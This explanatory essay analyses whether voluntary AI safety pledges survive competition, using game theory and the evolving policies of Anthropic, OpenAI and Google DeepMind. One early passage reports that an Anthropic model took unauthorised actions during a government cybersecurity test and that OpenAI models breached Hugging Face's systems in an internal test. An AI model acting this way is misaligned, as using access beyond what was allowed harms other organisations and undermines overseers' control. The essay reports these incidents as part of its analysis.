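# Can voluntary AI safety pledges survive competition between companies?

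## Voluntary safety pledges and why rivals' behaviour matters to them

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law requires an AI company to make or keep. Companies typically promise to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, and protect the models' weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some companies have also promised to withhold a model, or stop training it, when their safeguards are not ready. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and caution takes time and money that a less careful rival can spend on getting ahead.

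### What keeping a pledge costs

Testing takes time, and companies have to repeat it as models improve. Anthropic's first safety policy required it to test for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it finished a round three days late and then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Safeguards on a released model also use computing power. Anthropic's 2024 plans included AI classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. To save computing power, the company considered having a small model scan the traffic and using a stronger one only when something looked suspicious.

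Safety measures caused larger disruptions in the summer of 2026. An Anthropic model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test, and several OpenAI models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some of its own for two. Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies were reacting to incidents, but keeping a promise to stop and repair safeguards would also mean losing training time and product work.

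A company also earns nothing from customers for a model it does not sell. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. At the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted him calling this delay "very substantial in a race" where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

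Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a much smaller number in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimated that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run is delayed. He thought his model put the figure slightly too low. The two estimates can both be right, since Amodei was counting weeks of delay to one project and Lifland was modelling when a capability arrives. If Lifland is right, a company can delay a project by six weeks and lose much less than six weeks of progress relative to its rivals.

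### Unilateral, conditional and joint pledges

A unilateral pledge binds one company whatever its rivals do. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company as "unilaterally adopting" this policy. A conditional pledge becomes stricter or looser depending on what rival developers do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to stay in line with stricter standards where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. In a joint pledge, several companies commit to the same terms, as 16 did at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

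Unilateral and conditional pledges can overlap. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, pointed out that a footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Even its unilateral promises were therefore conditional in principle.

Many pledges also depend on what a model can do. For example, a company may promise tighter security once a model could help someone build a biological weapon. That condition concerns only the company's own product, so such a pledge can be entirely unilateral.

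### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The early pledges still deserve a close look because later ones reuse their vocabulary and much of their structure. The administration that negotiated the earliest pledges has since left office, and Anthropic had revised its own policy eight times by July 2026. Governments have also drawn on company policies of this type in binding rules. Williams and Freund list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among them.

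On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House. The official fact sheet, in the archive copy AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight promises appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

- to have testers inside and outside the company attack its models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
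- to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish reports on what models can and cannot do;
- to give priority to research on societal risks;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

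Where the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by then. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

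The commitments included no means of enforcement. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Claims Journal (2023) noted that some called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. American consumer law offers limited help, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives the public but has no general power to make a developer test or withhold a model. More fundamentally, signatories had to test their models and report on the tests, but they did not have to withhold a model that did badly.

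Anthropic addressed that gap on 19 September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first of the policies now called if-then commitments, under which, if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, described how such commitments generally work in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance, and a model that reaches it needs further protection. The difficult and costly measures don't apply to models that pose no such risk.

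Anthropic's announcement set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program was level 1, and the chatbots of the day were level 2. Level 3 was for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show some ability to act on their own. Level 4 was left undefined. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if world-class testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, which it contrasted with merely promising to run the tests. It would also have to temporarily stop training more powerful models if scaling outpaced its safety work. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt the same standard and so start a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes rivals to match it.

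A company gives up little when it makes an if-then pledge, because most of the sacrifices come when a model nears the tripwire. In 2023, Anthropic could assure its customers that its policy would not alter current uses of Claude, its AI model. Adopting the policy did not show whether the company would accept those sacrifices later, when competing with stronger rivals.

Other developers adopted the format, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund had counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. The evaluation group METR compared three such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate.

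The Seoul commitments made the format a joint pledge. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

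Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to the terms reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

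On paper this is much stronger than anything in the White House text. But each signatory sets its own thresholds. It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold some sensitive commercial information. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its risks. The text gives no one the power to fine a signatory or order it to stop. All 16 signatories agreed to the same wording, but a company that sets its threshold high gives up less than one that sets it low.

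### Collective action and two games

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Overfishing is the usual example. Every crew would be better off if the whole fleet caught less and let the stock recover, but a crew that holds back alone leaves its fish to the others. In the debate about AI, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defecting means cutting it to move faster. When each company's cut gives the others a reason to cut theirs, the result is a race to the bottom. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur such a race.

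A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the safety benefit is limited because the danger from their models remains. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down by itself without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

How bad the problem is depends on what the companies want, and game theory has two standard models for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner goes home with nothing. With two AI companies, A and B, the games rank the outcomes for A like this (B's ranking is the mirror image):

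| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep up safety | Second best | Best |
| A cuts safety, B keeps it up | Best | Second best |
| Both cut safety | Third | Third |
| A keeps up safety, B cuts it | Worst | Worst |

Only the top two rows differ, but that changes what a sensible company does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does best by cutting safety whatever it expects B to do. If B is careful, A takes the lead, and if B cuts safety too, A avoids falling behind. B reasons the same way, so both cut safety and get their third choice, when they could have had their second by both being careful.

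In the stag hunt, A prefers to be careful if it expects B to be careful, and to cut corners on safety if it expects B to do so. Either pattern can last once it has set in, so two companies that would both rather be careful can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

In a stag hunt, neither company has a reason to cut its safety work if inspectors or shared test results convince it that the other is keeping up its own. The same assurance achieves nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rival is being careful can get ahead by cutting its own safety work. In that case the payoffs must change, for instance through fines, legal liability, or the loss of customers and staff when a company breaks its word.

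Whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how much a lead is worth to them and how much of the harm from a careless model they would bear themselves. A company has reason to prefer shared caution to any other outcome if it expects an accident to ruin the whole industry, itself included, but not if it expects the winner to take nearly everything and outsiders to suffer most of the damage. Anthropic's own statements contain elements of both games. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, the company argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. This is the remedy for a stag hunt. In the same passage, it called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" because whoever carried on could inherit the lead, which is the reasoning of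 a player in a prisoner's dilemma. If the incentive is that large, verification helps only if companies caught defecting are penalised.

There are three positions on how competition affects voluntary safety pledges. The first is that competition defeats unilateral pledges, because a company that pays for safety when its rivals don't will fall behind them. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield expressed this worry in game-theoretic terms in 2019. The second, which Anthropic adopted in its February 2026 rewrite, is that a company should tie its most demanding pledges to what its rivals do. The third, which Amodei (2026) argues for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that reputation can sustain pledges, because recruits, customers and the press reward responsible companies and so push the others to follow.

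## The case that competition undermines pledges made by one company alone

### How one company's cut spreads

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the cost of careful development and then suppose that the first company to finish gains the most, the second less, and the third less still. An early company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce data, hardware and researchers.

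Under those conditions, a company that cuts its safety work can expect to finish higher. Its rivals can then expect to finish lower, so each has a reason to cut as well. If they all do, the ranking barely changes, but every company is building a riskier system. The cuts can continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't generally race each other to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of a safety failure. These forces set a minimum level of safety, and companies compete above it.

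"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) argues that markets, liability law and regulation put less pressure on AI companies to make their products safe than on companies in more established industries. Customers can't easily judge how risky a complex model is, and developers struggle to measure the risk themselves. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a disaster could cost more than the company is able to pay. Regulators need detailed knowledge of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

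### When being careful is worthwhile

Askell and colleagues reduce the decision to four outcomes. Each letter stands for the value of one outcome to the company making the choice. Companies that cooperate on safety still compete on everything else.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then rational when

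p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is the average result of being careful, and the right side is the average result of cutting safety. Each of the five quantities gives one factor that favours cooperation. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers.

- High trust means a higher p. A company can earn its rivals' trust by being open about what it spends on safety.
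- Shared upside means a higher a. Good safety norms, set early, can prevent accidents that would hurt every company.
- Low exposure means a higher b, so that a careful company loses less when its rival is careless. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so those that switched had little to fear from any that did not.
- Low advantage means a lower c. A maker of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the standard, because its plugs would not fit most devices.
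- Shared downside means a lower d. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body.

(One footnote in the 2019 paper has b and c moving in the opposite directions. The inequality supports the version given here, as do the paper's own descriptions of the factors.)

If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, the inequality can be rearranged to give the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is worthwhile:

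p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

The numbers in the next table are invented, purely as an illustration.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Being careful alone costs less | 10 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1/3 |
| A race does more damage to both | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Cutting safety alone pays more | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | None: never worthwhile |

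At the starting point, a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful too. Raising b from 0 to 3 halves that threshold. A government could raise b by keeping careless companies out of part of the market, even if each company's estimate of whether its rival will be careful stays the same.

Raising c to 12 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company certain that its rival will be careful gets 12 by cutting safety and only 10 by being careful, so no amount of trust is enough to make it careful. Trust can even make a company less careful. If b is 5, c is 12 and d is 4, a company does better to be careful only when it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to be careful. It still gains by cutting safety if its rival is careful, but if its rival is careless, it does better to be careful because both being careless is the worst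 outcome for each.

### How a narrow lead lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an earlier model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

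A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then roughly the probability that its AI avoids disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected utility is (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity towards the leader. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. To avoid being overtaken, the leader keeps its safety down to Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the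 chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%.

What the teams know about each other also matters. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where e is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
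| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when none of them knows anyone's capability. When enmity between teams is low and skimping on safety gives a large advantage, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skimping on safety gives little advantage. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors.

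The authors did not model pledges, but a unilateral one is easy to add. Suppose that the leader, again 0.2 ahead with enmity at 0.5, promises complete safety and keeps its word. A lone rival will overtake it, but only needs to lower its own safety to just under 0.8. The company that made the pledge loses the race, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. But if a third team is 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other, the winner's safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In this model, whether one company's restraint helps depends on how closely matched the remaining companies are.

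The leading developers are now closely matched. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI also found that the best models with openly published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 and, in a separate comparison, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A company may have a larger lead internally than a ranking of available models shows, and Anthropic was holding back new advanced models in late November 2026.

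### Evidence that companies feel the pressure

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that could follow once AI automates AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

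The statement is good evidence of what people inside these companies believe, but it doesn't show that any company cut a particular safety measure because of a rival. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that it did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, but pressure from rivals is a convenient explanation for a company that wants to move fast anyway.

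Martin reached a similar view that September in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin wrote that the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, however, their situation is a stag hunt, which is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma.

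Martin also pointed to pressure from investors. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week when their leaders called for a slowdown. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. In a post quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he accepted that measures such as monitoring have "significant costs", but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

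There is less evidence about what companies do. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder reported in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, and that sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had also committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models.

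The experience of METR, an outside tester, fits part of this account. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. It later said it had evaluated o3, another OpenAI model, "in a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The timing fits the theory that competition shortens testing. GPT-4 had six months of testing and then led for about a year, while o3 arrived when leads lasted weeks. But two models are too few to tell whether competition or better testing tools explain the change, and the claim about OpenAI's motive relies on unnamed sources.

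However, Anthropic's delay to its next model shows that a company can sometimes absorb the cost of slowing down alone.

### How far the assumptions hold

Askell and colleagues flagged several weak points in their own argument. The most important is that being first may not be an advantage. A company that comes later can build on the leader's research, learn from its experience with customers and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, and they present their own analysis as a study of more pessimistic scenarios.

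Seven-week leads make first place look less valuable, since a company that reaches it soon loses it, but companies still have a reason to hurry. The paper also considers a race with no finish line, in which companies speed up just to stay ahead, especially when the gaps are small. That describes the present contest better than the single prize in *Racing to the Precipice*, unless one company's AI begins to improve itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Epoch's index measures capability, not customers or revenue, so it can't show how much a brief lead is worth.

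In the payoff table, safety is also a yes-or-no choice that rivals can see. Real companies can spend a little less on testing, or fall short without meaning to. During the dispute over OpenAI's testing in April 2025, a rival reading the news could not tell whether days of partly automated testing met an acceptable standard, so it could not tell whether OpenAI had defected. Cooperation is therefore more fragile than it looks in the table, because a company may cut its own safety work in response to a cut its rival never made.

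Two simplifications have the opposite effect. The table describes a single round, which the authors expect makes the outlook too bleak, because companies that meet repeatedly can respond to good conduct in kind. The authors also treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this. Staff and managers often care about harm for its own sake, and the authors warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

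### What the 2019 paper proposes

Askell and colleagues suggest four remedies, each meant to improve at least one of the five factors:

- correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict;
- work together on shared research problems, within the limits of antitrust law;
- open more of AI development to outside scrutiny;
- reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law or early access to new computing hardware.

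*Pacing the Frontier* was partly an attempt at the first of these. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

Greater openness may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers are mostly concerned with different information. Publishing safety tests gives rivals a reason to trust a company, while revealing how close it is to the leader may give the leader a reason to hurry. But the results of a test for dangerous abilities can also show how close the company is to the leader.

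Penalties matter most in a prisoner's dilemma, and the nuclear industry has one way of arranging them. Askell and colleagues note that its inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme of self-regulation. They suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

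## The case for making a company's safety policy depend on its rivals

OpenAI made an early conditional pledge in its 2018 charter. It wanted to keep the last stage of development from becoming a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI itself would therefore judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success.

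### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

A clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with careless rivals instead. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. The company promised that it would then:

- rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
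- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. OpenAI itself assesses whether it is met, and once people can get help with a weapon from one company's model, OpenAI could argue that a second such model adds little danger. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is firmer. Two companies with the same clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could let its safeguards become weaker than the other's. But a company without the clause could cut its safeguards as far as it liked, and OpenAI could then cut its own to just above that level.

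In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported criticism of the update. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone".

OpenAI still uses the framework to which it added the clause. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, commits the company to keep using and developing that earlier framework. Under the later document's rule on releases, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rule has no exception for what rivals do.

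Game theory offers a defence of conditions like these. A company can avoid the worst outcome in the payoff table, being careful alone, by staying careful only while its rival does. If the rival has made the same pledge, neither can gain for long by cutting safety, because the other will soon do the same. Each is then choosing between shared caution and a shared race, and even in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer shared caution. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing and respond before a lead becomes decisive.

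### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause when its safety work fell behind, but as Williams and Freund recount, the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government for regulation.

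METR had suggested a similar exception in a 2023 post, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic. METR said that a company using the exception should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

The exception was easy to overlook because in May 2025 Anthropic still introduced its policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards.

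Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, repeats this concession.

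The argument is strongest when several rivals are close together, since they would keep racing each other after the careful company slowed down. It is weaker if a company can pause and still influence the others. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead.

Anthropic also had reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its announcement of version 3.0 described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. The company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level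 of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky added that the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could greatly damage Anthropic, so the company was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. He saw the rewrite mainly as a way to correct design flaws.

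He also disagreed with the part of the collective action argument that treats the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thought a prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model for it. He wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If those companies would rather race than have everyone slow down, a promise to match their caution won't change their behaviour.

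### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises unconditionally to maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It lists protection against theft by the most capable states only as a recommendation for the industry.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the looser requirements then stay in place where the strict ones used to.

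An appendix to version 3.4 lists three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to models that Anthropic considers "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

| Situation | What triggers the promise | Evidence required | Is delay promised? |
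|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Yes, until Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
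| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about the safeguard | No, only "a significant effort" to match it |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads can expire quickly. Delaying shrinks the lead, and once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, it no longer has to delay, even if it has not contained the risk. Leads among released models now last only weeks, so Anthropic would need a much larger lead in unreleased models for the promise to produce a long delay.

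None of the three covers a close race in which a rival is careless. One such rival cancels the promise to match careful competitors, because that promise requires strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic wrote that in cases outside the table it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". It added that sentence in version 3.1, in April 2026, and described the revision as mostly a clarification.

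So Anthropic has promised to think hard about pausing, but not to pause, in the situation it used to justify the rewrite. If it concludes that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to proceed quietly.

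Google DeepMind has stated a similar condition in more general terms. It presented the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not adopt them itself unless other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not say what would trigger a change or what evidence it would require, and it did not promise to announce one. All three companies had therefore left themselves some room to respond to careless rivals before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

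### Did the change break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that it did, and that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. Karnofsky had anticipated the complaint on the day Anthropic released version 3.0. He wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily take the policy for a binding promise to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

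Both accounts can be largely right. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy's text, but it introduced the policy as a commitment about its future conduct, and people are entitled to rely on a company's main message more than on its caveats. Williams and Freund criticised the company for not correcting the impression this gave. But they had thought a pause unlikely under the old policy, and they preferred honesty about the company's limits to a commitment it would not follow.

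Anthropic could have kept the old promise and waited to use the exception until a rival forced it to. Karnofsky did not think this would have been obviously wrong, but he thought it would have given staff two incompatible plans to work from. He also thought that using the exception at the last moment would have taught other developers that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. One clear advantage of waiting is that Anthropic would have had to point to an actual rival passing an actual threshold before using the exception.

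### Can companies verify each other's safety, and who goes first?

Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Even with full access to a rival's documents, it might not be able to tell, because it also expects developers to disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to give rivals and the public something to judge, but the reports still depend heavily on what the company says about itself. Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to the overall assessment, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

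Even with better information, policies that depend on rivals could leave companies with weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and one rival both have highly capable models and weak safeguards, neither is clearly ahead, and the rival has copied Anthropic's terms. Neither can find strong evidence that the other has contained the risk, so neither has to delay. If both had strong safeguards, each would have to match the other. Both companies can comply fully with their policies in either case. As in the stag hunt, each company's caution depends on the other's, and a promise to match careful rivals doesn't require either company to act first.

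Anthropic's unconditional protections set a minimum, and its promise to copy affordable improvements could raise standards one safeguard at a time. Karnofsky also expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and press the weaker ones to improve. None of this helps much with expensive safeguards that no company has built yet, because one company would have to build them first or several would have to act together.

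### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

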